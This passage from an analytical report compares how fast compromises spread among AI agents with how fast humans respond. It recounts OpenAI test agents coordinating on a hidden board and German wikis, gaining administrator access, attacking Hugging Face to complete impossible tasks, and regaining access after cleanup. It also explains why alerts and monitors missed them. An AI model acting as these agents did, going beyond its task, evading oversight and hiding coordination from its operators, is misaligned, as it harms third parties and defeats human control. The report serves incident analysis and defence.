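The 20-minute figure depends on the model's assumption that a round lasts seven minutes, which is the time one agent took to copy another's mailbox. Identical agents would need four hours if a round lasted about 80 minutes, and ten hours if it lasted three and a half hours. Agents probably looked at the board more often than that, since each one posted about every eight minutes on average in the first three hours. But an agent busy with another project might have taken an hour or more to switch after reading about the attack.

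Although the agents shared a model, their contexts differed. They had different tasks and budgets, had joined the board at different times, and had read different messages. Baumann and Starnini found that agents on one model vary even with identical prompts. A slow climb therefore rules out identical agents in identical situations, but the shared model could still have made all of the agents more likely to join than agents on another model would have been.

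The same two percentages could also arise without any peer influence. If every agent that had not yet joined had a 19% chance of joining each hour, participation would rise from 20% to 90% in ten hours. Joining would peak in the first hour, at about 80 agents, and fall to about 53 between 08:00 and 09:00. The actual peak was higher, at 100 agents, and came later, which suggests that joining sped up, although some of those 100 may not have been among the 533.

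Even a faster pace would not prove that agents were responding to the number of others involved. There is no sign that they could see a running count. News of each breakthrough also made the attack look more promising, which could have drawn in agents regardless of how many others had joined. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to show copies of the same agent the same news with different numbers of participants, as Baumann and Starnini did with political posts.

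### Agents that declined or never joined

Most agents in the test never used the board. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were at most 6% of them. Even if only 30% of the agents had impossible tasks, at least 80% of those agents didn't use it. The investigation covered only agents that had used the board, so it can't show whether the others never found it, ran out of time or chose not to cheat.

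About 500 of the agents on the board did not join the attack, but fewer than that resisted it. Over 90% of the 533 established agents joined, so at most 53 of them stayed out. The other 450 or so agents who didn't join had spent less time on the board beforehand or were there at other times. Many had presumably stopped before 11 July or arrived after the main coordinators had gone.

A few agents did refuse. One concluded that another agent's uploads to Hugging Face were malicious and decided to avoid them. A second kept using stolen credentials but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. More often, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway. One of these reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

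Caution could also spread through the board, not just harmful plans, as with the privacy manifesto on Microsoft's platform. One agent found a way to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the others to approve or veto the idea. Another agent vetoed it as an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped it. But the agent that vetoed it had found the first way into Hugging Face, so its caution was narrow.

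### What the investigators could examine

The investigators' understanding of the incident changed as OpenAI gave them more data. On their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, covering about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, they received transcripts covering slightly more than 90% of the activity on the board. They checked 100 randomly chosen messages and traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them.

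The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so Wijk and colleagues estimated the times from clues such as clock readings. In about 139,000 test cases, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. But the tests favoured stretches of transcript with many clues, and the worst estimate was about nine hours off. Errors of a few minutes hardly matter for a climb that takes hours, though they would have made a 20-minute climb difficult to measure.

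Most transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. The model made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. They found no case of it lying to them but could not rule that out. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently all as small tests.

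The investigators could not run the internal model, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident, so they couldn't compare it with a different model in the same situation. This is the investigation's most important gap on the question of shared models. The investigators' remit also excluded the training that had shaped the model's behaviour.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR's requirements for a full investigation include running every model involved and searching the training data for similar incidents, neither of which OpenAI allowed here. OpenAI also asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues give a formal start date of 26 June but say that nearly all their data came from 7 July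 or later.

Critics have questioned how independent the work was. A reader commenting on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, praised the investigators but argued that their future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that they made some editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders, but they stand by their conclusions.

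These objections apply more to what the report leaves out than to its counts. OpenAI had little to gain from a finding that 700 of its agents had attacked another company, so there is no obvious reason to suspect the figure is too high. The report's explanation of why the agents behaved alike is weaker because it depends on training records that outsiders have not seen.

### Messages that outlast the agents

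Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that OpenAI traced the origins of the incident to 7 May, when it was testing an unreleased model. Agents were using an earlier board in late June, before the July one. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the software store while repairing a security flaw, and the replacement erased the earlier board. Anderson writes that OpenAI cleared it without having detected it, although Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff had traced an alert to such a board on 27 June.

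New agents started work on the evening of 7 July and had a new board within about 20 hours. The agent that founded the main board a few hours later did not know that another one existed. Erasing the messages had not removed the tendencies or the impossible tasks that led agents to write them. After 13 July, a later group of agents found the main board and adopted the practice of signing messages. The same habit could therefore return because agents reinvented it or because they read about it in what earlier agents had left behind.

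Other OpenAI agents left their messages on the public internet. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, 2026) reported in September 2026 that agents had turned DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers, into a message board. A group of researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, had found the messages while searching for signs of unauthorised agents. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the incident after the first story appeared.

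These agents were working on web research tasks with a time limit, and they left answers for one another. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, summarises the researchers' timeline:

| Date in 2026 | Activity |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents post test edits on another wiki |
| 24 May | Agents start posting lists of links on DseWiki |
| 2 June | A human moderator notices and cleans up |
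| 16 June | A surge begins, with about 13,000 edits in a week |
| 19 June | Agents notice that a moderator is deleting pages and make backup copies |
| 22 June | Activity falls to zero |
| 1–2 July | A last burst of edits appears, on a different topic |

Two weeks after the first clean-up, the messages returned in much larger numbers. OpenAI has not published how many agents were running, so the surge may reflect more agents at work rather than faster spread. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports a total of 18,000 messages under 3,700 names in six weeks. The agents chose their own names, and one agent could have used several, so 3,700 is not a count of agents.

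How the agents found this wiki is unknown. Willison suggests that they may have learned of it in training. If agents that used the wiki scored better, training could have built knowledge of it into the model, and later agents would have known where to look without reading any message from earlier ones. The knowledge would then have spread through the model's weights, and deleting the wiki's pages would not stop that spread. OpenAI has not confirmed this explanation.

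Researchers soon found similar activity on at least 12 more sites, according to *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026). Six of the affected wikis used hosting and software from the same person, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites*, so agents may have searched independently for a familiar type of site rather than followed each other from one to the next. None of these accounts identifies the models involved, so the wiki cases are better evidence of how long messages can persist than of what a shared model contributes.

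Anderson's review includes a similar case involving another developer's model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. In cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute, agents running the model used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. Some also used accounts that other agents had created. Ending one run therefore did not remove what its agents had left for the next.

The review also discusses GTG-1002, a hacking group that used Claude agents for espionage in 2025. The group had a central system break the work into harmless-looking pieces and hand them to sub-agents. All the agents ran Claude, but they acted together because people directed them, so the harmful plan did not have to spread from one agent to another.

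## Spread times against human response times

OpenAI began stopping the tests behind the July attack eleven days after agents had opened a message board on its rebuilt software store. It had taken at most ten hours for most of the established agents on that board to back the plan to attack Hugging Face. How much harm a compromise does depends on how fast it spreads compared with how fast people stop it. One that takes a day to spread can reach everything if people take a week to stop it.

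### The steps of a response

People have to notice that something is wrong, confirm that it isn't a false alarm, trace it to its source, decide to intervene, act, and then clean up any remaining copies. These steps overlap, and most published figures cover several of them together.

Noticing an intrusion often takes longer than any other part of the response. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that intruders in the cases it investigated in 2024 went undetected for a median of 11 days. The median was 10 days when the victim found the intrusion itself and 26 days when an outsider reported it. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* gives much longer averages, 181 days to identify a breach and another 60 to contain it. Very long cases raise an average more than a median, and the two companies studied different incidents. Both sets of figures mostly describe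 human intruders who try to stay hidden, so they are only a rough guide to how long people would take to notice compromised agents.

The time people take to confirm a problem and decide what to do is rarely reported separately, but OpenAI has had targets for both steps since July. It says its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. If both targets are met, the pause comes within about an hour of the first signal.

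Tracing what an intruder did can take hours with the help of AI, but explaining why agents misbehaved takes longer. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Working fast can also reduce the quality of an investigation. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Greenblatt, one of the three investigators of the July attack, half-jokingly called their six days of work a "slop-vestigation" because they relied so heavily on AI to read the records.

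People can respond quickly to a compromise only if someone has already prepared a way to do it. Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72% of American banks lacked kill switches for their AI models or protocols for reporting failures.

Cleanup can continue long after the spread has stopped. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took a median of 94 days to deal with passwords and keys leaked in GitHub repositories. A leaked key, like a payload in an agent's memory, stays dangerous until somebody cancels or deletes it.

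### How OpenAI found its own agents

Well before the attack, OpenAI had chances to respond. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 26 June, other agents gained administrator access to the software store, and the next day a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders correctly traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the store as a message board and a route into other systems. The on-call staff then advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the test.

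In this first episode, people noticed and traced the problem within about a day, but the decision took another eight days. OpenAI next intervened on 5 July, after the agents' activity had made the store crash. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time about the message board or what it meant. A rebuilt store was online about five and a half hours after staff opened the incident. Within another 47 hours, agents had reached the internet through it again.

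The second episode lasted longer:

| Event in July (UTC) | Time since the new board opened |
|---|---|
| Agents open a board on the rebuilt store (8 July, 16:01) | 0 |
| Agents obtain the first secrets from Hugging Face's systems (11 July, 04:38) | 2 days 13 hours |
| Agents' last recorded action at Hugging Face (13 July, 14:14) | 4 days 22 hours |
| A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI (19 July, 12:03) | 10 days 20 hours |
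| OpenAI begins stopping the tests (19 July, 17:37) | 11 days 2 hours |
| OpenAI connects its agents to the attack (20 July) | About 12 days |
| OpenAI reports the internal model's family shut down (23 July) | About 15 days |
| OpenAI shuts down one more version that it had missed (29 July) | About 21 days |

The alert on 19 July came nearly six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. It was triggered by unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems, which the agents were also attacking, and not by the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a worried customer asking whether its data was safe. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk that OpenAI gave in August.) OpenAI discovered the connection three days later, when it asked for help with some stolen credentials and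 learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover this if Hugging Face had not detected the intrusion independently.

Responders stopped the first test five hours and 34 minutes after the alert, which is quick for an ordinary intrusion. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. They also took control of an underlying server and created an administrator account. One agent solved its assigned task three minutes before responders began stopping the tests.

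Staff spent the first hours of 20 July removing what the agents had built, including 22 administrator accounts and 311 storage areas used for messages. But a group of agents active on 19 July had already regained administrator access with a signing key and code that earlier agents had left in the store. This group ran a different internal model from the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. It did not need to share a model with the earlier agents, or contact agents that were still running, to continue their work.

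Shutting down the shared model also took time. Its developer controlled every copy but did not find the last running version until ten days after the alert. The search would probably be harder for a company that had downloaded an open-weight model and made several versions of it.

OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, though the company designed the monitoring after it knew what had happened. In the June episode, an alert reached the right people and changed nothing. The new rule for serious alerts may matter more than the monitoring, because activity now stops unless someone can show that it is harmless.

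### How Hugging Face shut the agents out

Hugging Face stopped the attack before identifying who was behind it. The agents first obtained secrets from its systems early on Saturday 11 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) dates their last action to Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut network access. Noticing, confirming, deciding and acting therefore took at most 58 hours. That is much shorter than Mandiant's median time for noticing alone, but by early Sunday the agents had already gone from their first command on one machine to administrator access across several groups of servers, in less than 13 hours.

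The delay occurred even though several of Hugging Face's security tools had picked up parts of the attack. Their alerts did not get a high enough priority for anyone to connect them at the time. According to SANS, a security training organisation, the individual probes were too weak to trigger escalation. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as describing the successful route as "hidden inside the noise generated by the thousands of failed ones". The system that finally flagged the intrusion used a language model to sort and connect alerts.

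The weekend probably contributed too. Saturday was the busiest day of the attack, with 7,677 of about 17,600 recorded actions. One change listed in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is that a serious signal now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face wanted AI agents to trace the attack by reading its logs, but the safeguards on the commercial models it tried first could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers and did in hours what it says would usually take days. Responders who depend on a few hosted models can thus find all of them unavailable for the same reason, a co-failure in the defence.

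Even after that analysis, Hugging Face still did not know on 16 July which model had powered the attack. It found out only through OpenAI, a week after cutting the agents off. A victim can block agents from its own systems without knowing who operates them, but only the operator can stop them from trying other targets. For everyone else, the slow step was therefore the one OpenAI had to take.

Cleanup was laborious because the agents had scattered test code that looked like malicious software. According to SANS, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies instead of inspecting every machine. The agents had also encoded much of what they took, so a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets. A team that stopped there would have left the rest valid. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists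 replacing credentials in bulk among the measures that worked. Bulk replacement does not require a complete list of the stolen credentials.

### The wiki that nobody at OpenAI was watching

On DseWiki, the German wiki that OpenAI agents used as a message board, a human moderator noticed the activity nine days after the first lists of links appeared. The moderator could delete pages but could not contact the agents or their operator. Two weeks later the agents returned and made about 13,000 edits in a week, or 77 an hour, day and night, which is probably more than a volunteer could review.

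The public learned only in September that the agents were OpenAI's, more than three months after the activity began and at least two months after the last edits. OpenAI has not published when its staff first knew. Someone noticed the activity and acted fairly soon, but tracing it took months, and without tracing the clean-up did not last.

### Slammer and the CrowdStrike update

Two older failures of ordinary software show how fast each route can be when nothing slows it down.

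The Slammer worm, which appeared on 25 January 2003, spread by the contact route. It attacked a flaw in Microsoft's database software for which a patch had existed for six months. Each infected computer sent thousands of copies a second to random internet addresses. Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, the worm would have spread from one machine to 75,000, roughly the number they observed, in under two and a half minutes. It actually took about ten minutes to infect 90% of vulnerable machines, because its own traffic clogged the networks. No human response could have made much difference in those ten minutes, and operators then spent hours blocking the worm.

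A copy of the Slammer worm fitted into a single network packet and needed no reply, whereas an agent has to call a model, often several times, before it passes anything on. Slammer worked on every unpatched machine it reached, while a payload sent between agents works on some agents some of the time. Slammer also picked its targets from the whole internet, whereas most agents deal with a limited set of contacts.

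Slow model calls alone do not make agents safe, though. Suppose each of the company's 1,000 agents responds to a message as soon as it arrives and needs 30 seconds to read it and send it to four others. If the payload always works, it reaches about 930 agents in three minutes. The same calculation with a five-minute cycle gave half an hour, so most of the protection comes from the agents' schedules.

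Slammer existed only in a computer's working memory, so a restart removed it, although an unpatched machine could be reinfected. The payload in AgentWorm survived every restart because the agents had saved it in their start-up files.

The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 resembles the common-cause route, because no computer infected another. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent customers' Windows computers a faulty update that made them crash when they loaded it. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, by which time it had disabled about 8.5 million machines, an average of roughly 1,800 a second. Many of them could not start properly to receive the corrected version, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. CrowdStrike reported that 97% of the affected sensors (its software on those machines) were working again on 25 July, about six days later, which is more than a hundred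 times as long as the company took to withdraw the update.

A hosted model should be easier to repair, since agents get the corrected version at their next call. But a crashed computer does no further damage, while an agent on a compromised model keeps sending messages, changing files and spending money. The 78 minutes also depended on the fault being obvious. The subtler faults that AI providers described lasted for days or weeks.

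### Spread and response side by side

The table below combines these cases with results from earlier sections. Figures marked "no clock time" are in rounds, cycles or steps, which have no fixed length.

| Case | Evidence | Extent of spread | Time to spread | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 agents on one model, R = 4 | Calculation | About two thirds | 25 minutes | None included |
| Gu and colleagues | Simulation | Nearly all of a million agents | 27–31 rounds (no clock time) | None included |
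| Zhang and colleagues, projection | Simulation | Most of 40,000 agents | 7–8 cycles (no clock time) | Constant clean-up, assumed |
| Wang and Saxena | Simulation | 400 trading agents | 1 decision cycle (no clock time) | No human response |
| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | Experiment | 60–100% of 30 assistants | Up to 60 steps (no clock time) | None included |
| Zhang and colleagues, one trace | Experiment | One agent to the next | About 2 minutes | None included |
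| Microsoft Research, circulating message | Live test | 6 agents | Within about 12 minutes | Platform limits ended it |
| OpenAI agents' main board | Incident | 1 to 53 agents | 3 hours | About 11 days until OpenAI began stopping tests |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Incident | 20% to over 90% of 533 agents | 4–10 hours | Cut off within 58 hours, traced to OpenAI in 9 days |
| DseWiki | Incident | About 13,000 edits | 1 week | 9 days to the first clean-up, over 3 months to public attribution |
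| Slammer | Incident, ordinary software | 90% of vulnerable machines | 10 minutes | Hours of blocking |
| CrowdStrike update | Incident, ordinary software | 8.5 million computers | 78 minutes | Withdrawn in 78 minutes, 97% repaired in about 6 days |

The response times are not all measured from the same point, so small differences between rows mean little, though large ones are harder to dismiss. In both incidents on OpenAI's software store, the agents' activity grew within hours, but the company that ran them took more than a week to stop it.

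### Does a compromise spread "in minutes"?

A single hand-over between agents can happen faster than people respond. In AgentWorm's trace, an agent passed on the payload about two minutes after receiving it. In the July attack, agents posted stolen Hugging Face credentials to their board 26 minutes after obtaining the first secrets. Microsoft's test also supports the claim that spread outpaces human response, for a handful of agents on short timers.

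Spread through larger groups appears to take hours. The fastest timed spread to at least fifty agents is that of the July board, which reached 53 in three hours, leaving aside the doubtful figure of over 100 agents for Microsoft's message. Wijk and colleagues add that within four hours the agents had worked out a universal way to cheat on the test. According to a METR statement in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), once one agent had designed a way to extract files from Hugging Face, hundreds of others were using it "within hours". Some of those agents may have been slow only because they were busy, but that would also be true of agents in a company.

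No one has observed a compromise spreading by contact to hundreds or thousands of AI agents within minutes; such speeds have only been calculated. The 25-minute example depends on invented contact rates, and the largest simulations do not model real time. They show that such speeds are possible under certain conditions, not that they are typical. However, there are few observed cases, and the agents in them were not built to spread anything. A deliberate attacker who chose a busy channel could probably spread a compromise faster.

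On the common-cause route, a compromise can realistically spread within minutes when a developer changes a hosted model for everyone at once. CrowdStrike's update shows that ordinary software can fail on this scale in little over an hour. But OpenAI chose to take about a day to release the sycophantic version of GPT-4o to all its users.

A market can react in minutes without any AI agents. When a fake press release about the technology company Emulex appeared in 2000, the company lost $2.2 billion of its value in 16 minutes, as Wang and Saxena recount. Their simulated agents sold after reading the same press release. Because sales take effect quickly and are hard to undo, a response that took an hour would be too slow to prevent the harm, even if the false claim had reached only part of the market.

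### Why slow spread can still win

If the number of affected agents doubles at a steady rate, what matters is how many doublings fit into the response time. Starting from one agent, a compromise reaches 50 after about 5.6 doublings. To hold it to 50 of the company's 1,000 agents, people have to finish responding within these times:

| Doubling time | Time available to stop at 50 agents |
|---|---|
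| 2.5 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 2 hours 49 minutes |
| 1 day | 5.6 days |

OpenAI's new one-hour target would be too slow in the first case but would leave time to spare in the second, provided that the monitors detect the activity early. An organisation that takes 11 days to notice, like the median victim in Mandiant's data, would respond too late in all three. By then, even a compromise that doubles only once a day would have had time to reach all 1,000 agents.

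Slow spread also makes the signal weaker. Suppose the company's monitoring raises an alarm when agents send more than 20 suspicious messages in an hour. If a payload spreads to five new agents a day, and each sends one suspicious message daily, it won't reach that rate until it controls 480 agents, after 96 days. The total number of messages would look alarming long before then, but the alarm measures only the hourly rate. Hugging Face's tools had a similar weakness because they checked each probe separately, while the pattern was spread across thousands of them.

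People may also be watching the wrong thing. OpenAI's tools correctly flagged network scanning in June and unusual account use in July, but neither alert was about the messages through which the agents' plans were spreading. Agents left these messages on the software store, at first in files and from 8 July in folder names. Wijk and colleagues could read them afterwards and see them accumulate from hour to hour. OpenAI had access to the same record during the attack, and it would have given staff more than two days' warning before the breach.

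A problem in a shared model can be harder to detect than one that spreads from agent to agent, because it can affect every agent at once. Faulty machines are commonly detected by comparing them with their neighbours, which works well while only a few are affected. If a model update makes all 1,000 agents slightly worse on the same morning, none of them stands out. The company would have to compare them with their own past work, or with agents on a different model or an earlier version. Customers elsewhere would see the same decline, but each would think it was a local problem until somebody collected the complaints, as happened with the Claude faults in 2025.

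## Tests of measures that slow or stop the spread

A company can reduce the harm from a compromise by limiting how many agents receive a bad model version, how often agents contact one another, how likely each contact is to pass on the compromise, or how long a payload survives, or by responding faster. Researchers have tested several defences against spread from agent to agent in closed experiments. The evidence for measures that stop a bad model version from reaching many agents at once comes mostly from long experience with ordinary software.

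### Limiting exposure to a bad model version

Suppose the company stages a release, moving ten of its 1,000 agents to the new version on Monday, 90 more on Tuesday and the other 900 on Wednesday, as long as no problems appear. At one decision every five minutes, the first ten make 2,880 decisions on Monday. An update that raises the error rate from 1% to 2% would cause about 58 errors that day instead of 29. That increase is well outside normal variation, so the company could detect it if someone checked the answers. But an update that causes a serious error once in 10,000 decisions has a 75% chance of causing none on Monday, and a dormant trigger would probably go undetected at every stage.

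If the new version fixes a security flaw, this schedule also leaves 990 agents exposed for an extra day and 900 of them for a second. Attackers who learn of the flaw from the announcement of the fix can use that time. The faulty file that CrowdStrike sent to all its customers in 2024 belonged to a class of security updates that the company did not stage because they were meant to arrive fast. CrowdStrike has since begun staging these updates.

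Customers can also fix the version, so that their agents call one dated release of the model until they choose to change it. Matsuoka recommends also recording the exact version of the prompts, tools, add-ons and approved memory, and treating a change to any of them as a new release. Many CrowdStrike customers had deliberately stayed on an older version of its software, but the faulty file came through a separate channel and crashed their computers. Similarly, fixing the model version would not have protected Claude Code users from the harness changes of spring 2026. Developers also eventually retire old models, and a company that stays on an old version misses any improvement in resistance to attack.

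Rolling back to the previous version of the model requires that version to be available and someone with the authority to order the change. OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o. A rollback also doesn't correct the agents' notes, so if the purchasing agents misread delivery dates for a day, the restored model will treat the wrong dates in the notes as correct.

### Switching to a fallback model

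A fallback model from another developer keeps agents working when the main model fails or receives a bad update. It needs testing on a company's real tasks, because prompts and tool calls that work with one model can fail with another. Sending about 5% of ordinary work to the fallback every day would reveal such problems early, but the company would have to maintain two set-ups.

The backup model's security also needs testing, because models differ widely in how well they resist injected instructions. An emergency switch to a less resistant model could make a payload much more likely to work while staff are busy with the original failure.

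The fallback also has to handle the load when thousands of other companies switch in the same minute, which a company can't test by rehearsing its own switch. Suppose load roughly follows the 2025 shares of enterprise spending (Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21%). If all of Anthropic's enterprise customers moved to OpenAI at once, OpenAI's enterprise load would rise to about two and a half times normal. If they split between OpenAI and Google in proportion to size, both would carry nearly double their normal load. Customers can ease the surge by pausing work that isn't urgent and having each agent wait a random time before it retries. They can also pay for reserved capacity.

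### Fewer contacts and slower contacts

A rate limit caps how many messages an agent may send in a given time. In the earlier example with one shared model and an R of 4, the company could cut the contacts from four to two per five-minute cycle, or double the generation time by having agents read messages every ten minutes. The table gives the total number affected, allowing for repeated contacts.

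| Minutes | No limits | Half the contacts | Double the generation time | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 20 | about 280 | about 30 | 21 | 7 |
| 30 | about 930 | about 110 | about 80 | 15 |
| 60 | about 980 | about 760 | about 930 | about 110 |

Either measure alone lengthens the doubling time from 2.5 to five minutes, so the early results are similar. A security team that needs half an hour to respond finds roughly a tenth as many affected agents as it would without limits. The later results differ because halving the contacts also lowers R to 2, so the payload levels off at about 800 agents. If R had started at 1.6, halving the contacts would have made the spread die out.

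In this example, doubling the generation time slows the spread but does not change R. It can also lower R if responders remove affected agents after a set number of minutes, because slower agents then make fewer contacts before removal. Both measures also delay useful messages. A ten-minute wait hardly matters for an office supply order, but it could matter for an agent that handles urgent customer problems.

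### Making each contact less likely to succeed

An agent that receives a summary from another agent often can't see the evidence behind it. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) had an attacker mislead a worker agent, which then reported its conclusion to an aggregator, an agent that combines reports. None of the five aggregators they tested, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, was ever wrong when the worker was honest, but they gave the wrong answer 94.7% to 98.0% of the time when the worker was misled. When a verifier supplied the original source, the aggregators made no errors in 780 trials, even though the workers were still misled.

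The result was less clear in a working agent harness. Forged records misled the system in 15 of 40 trials. Requiring the sub-agent to quote the original record reduced this to 3 of 40, and warning that the records might be unreliable reduced it to 1 of 40. The difference between 3 and 1 is too small to be meaningful with so few trials, so the simpler warning may work as well as quotation.

Quoting a source helps only if the reader can recognise a bad one. The forgeries in these tests had two deliberate clues, a date earlier than that of the record they claimed to correct and a missing catalogue line. When Wang and Mannby removed both clues from one type of forgery, Claude Opus 5 accepted it in 175 of 180 trials and GPT-5.6 Sol in all 180, even though both models read the files themselves.

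In one of the experiments, sharing a model was safer than mixing models. Against one set of forgeries, Opus 5 made one error in 180 trials when it read the files itself. When the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 read them for it, the system made 75 errors, and when a second copy of Opus 5 did, it made none. A company that mixes models to save money may therefore make it easier for false claims to enter.

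Another approach is to give less weight to agents that have been wrong before. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* combined this with checking claims against outside evidence and disabling any agent whose share of false claims exceeded 20%. It tested the defence with six agents on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, which discussed 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. R fell from 1.08 to 0.81, and the share of false claims fell from 11.8% to 7.2%. The outside check contributed most, reducing the share to 8.9% when used alone.

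Even with R at 0.81, false claims were 8% more common in the last round than in the first, presumably because agents kept producing new ones. When an attacker biased the outside check, the defence lowered R from 1.21 to 0.91. Every run used the same three models, so the study doesn't show whether the defence would work as well in a fleet with only one model.

Lower trust is also the remedy in Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, who apply a model of human opinion to groups of agents. In a simplified version, each agent's next opinion is a mixture of its original view, with weight γ, and the average view of its peers, with weight 1 − γ. If one agent never changes its mind and each of the others gives it a share w of their attention, the others eventually move this fraction of the way to its position:

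(1 − γ)w / [1 − (1 − γ)(1 − w)].

With six agents that trust all their peers equally, w is 0.2. If γ is also 0.2, the stubborn agent moves the others 44% of the way to its position. Halving their trust in it reduces this to 29%, while raising γ to 0.5 instead reduces it to 17%. If γ is zero, the others eventually adopt the stubborn agent's position completely if they trust it at all. But agents with a high γ also resist correct arguments, so groups of them find it harder to agree. Abedini and colleagues therefore lower trust only in agents that appear adversarial. They report that this also works against attackers who adapt, given suitable settings.

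### Removing a payload and keeping it out

Cowpox, a defence against the altered image in Agent Smith, spreads a cure by the same route as the infection. In *Cowpox*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) placed the defence on four of 128 agents, all running LLaVA-1.5. When a defended agent judges that an image has made it produce harmful text, it creates a harmless image that agents are more likely to choose from their albums than the altered one. Other agents then pass it on. In the researchers' model of the spread, infection eventually disappears if the cure converts infected agents faster than the altered image converts cured ones.

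Without Cowpox, the share of agents infected at one time peaked at 99% to 100%. With it, the peak was 55% to 78%, and the share fell to about 3% or less by round 50. With 16 defended agents, the peak was around 40%. But with four defended agents, the image had still infected 84% to 92% of the population at least once by round 32. That may be acceptable if an infected agent only produces offensive text, but recovery comes too late if each agent sends out a password the first time it is infected.

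The cure also leads agents to keep choosing the same one or two harmless images, which makes their conversations monotonous. It can't restore all the information lost to the infection.

*Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2026) tests a defence in which every agent examines itself before it talks to others. The agent simulates conversations between four invented characters. If all of them keep choosing the same image and saying similar things, the agent is probably infected. It then deletes its newest image or repeatedly splits its album in half to find the image that caused the infection. In 128-agent tests, at most 5.5% of agents ever became infected, and in most settings none did after the start, because the defence removed the altered images before the first conversation. When the researchers retested Cowpox, the attack reached 94% or more of agents at some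 point in most settings.

This protection runs on every agent and roughly doubles the running time, whereas Cowpox needs only about 3% of agents. The protection removed 97.7% of altered images but kept only 80.6% of harmless ones. Deleting the newer half of each album removed only 51.7% of the altered images. The diagnosis depends on infected agents becoming repetitive, so it would probably not detect a plausible but wrong supplier code.

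Payloads on real agent platforms can survive in many places besides an album. Matsuoka lists memory databases, search indexes, summaries, start-up files, add-ons and configuration, and warns that replacing the model does not clean any of them. In May 2026, malware in about 323 software packages wrote itself into the start-up settings of coding agents and then searched for other projects to copy itself into. Clearing an agent's conversation or replacing its model would not have removed the malware.

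Partial cleaning can fail within minutes. Suppose the payload has reached the company's whole fleet, and staff clean 950 agents but miss the stored copies on the other 50. If those 50 become active together and R is still 4, about 610 agents are affected ten minutes later. Matsuoka therefore recommends cutting off credentials, automatic forwarding and synchronisation first. Staff should then rebuild memory from records of known origin instead of restoring a whole backup, which may contain the payload. They should return permissions gradually and stop cleaned agents from synchronising with contaminated ones.

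It is easier to prevent a payload from being saved at all. In the AgentWorm experiments, which Matsuoka reviews, running each agent in a disposable environment that couldn't change its start-up files reduced complete infections to zero. The most specific written warning reduced them only from 65% to 37%. Yet none of the 82 public configurations the researchers examined had this isolation switched on.

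### Which defences faced an attacker who adapts

A defence that stops a fixed set of attacks may fail once attackers know how it works. Matsuoka cites a study by Nasr and colleagues, who adapted attacks to twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time, although many had originally been reported to stop almost every attack.

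| Defence | Agents tested | Main result | Attacks used |
|---|---|---|---|
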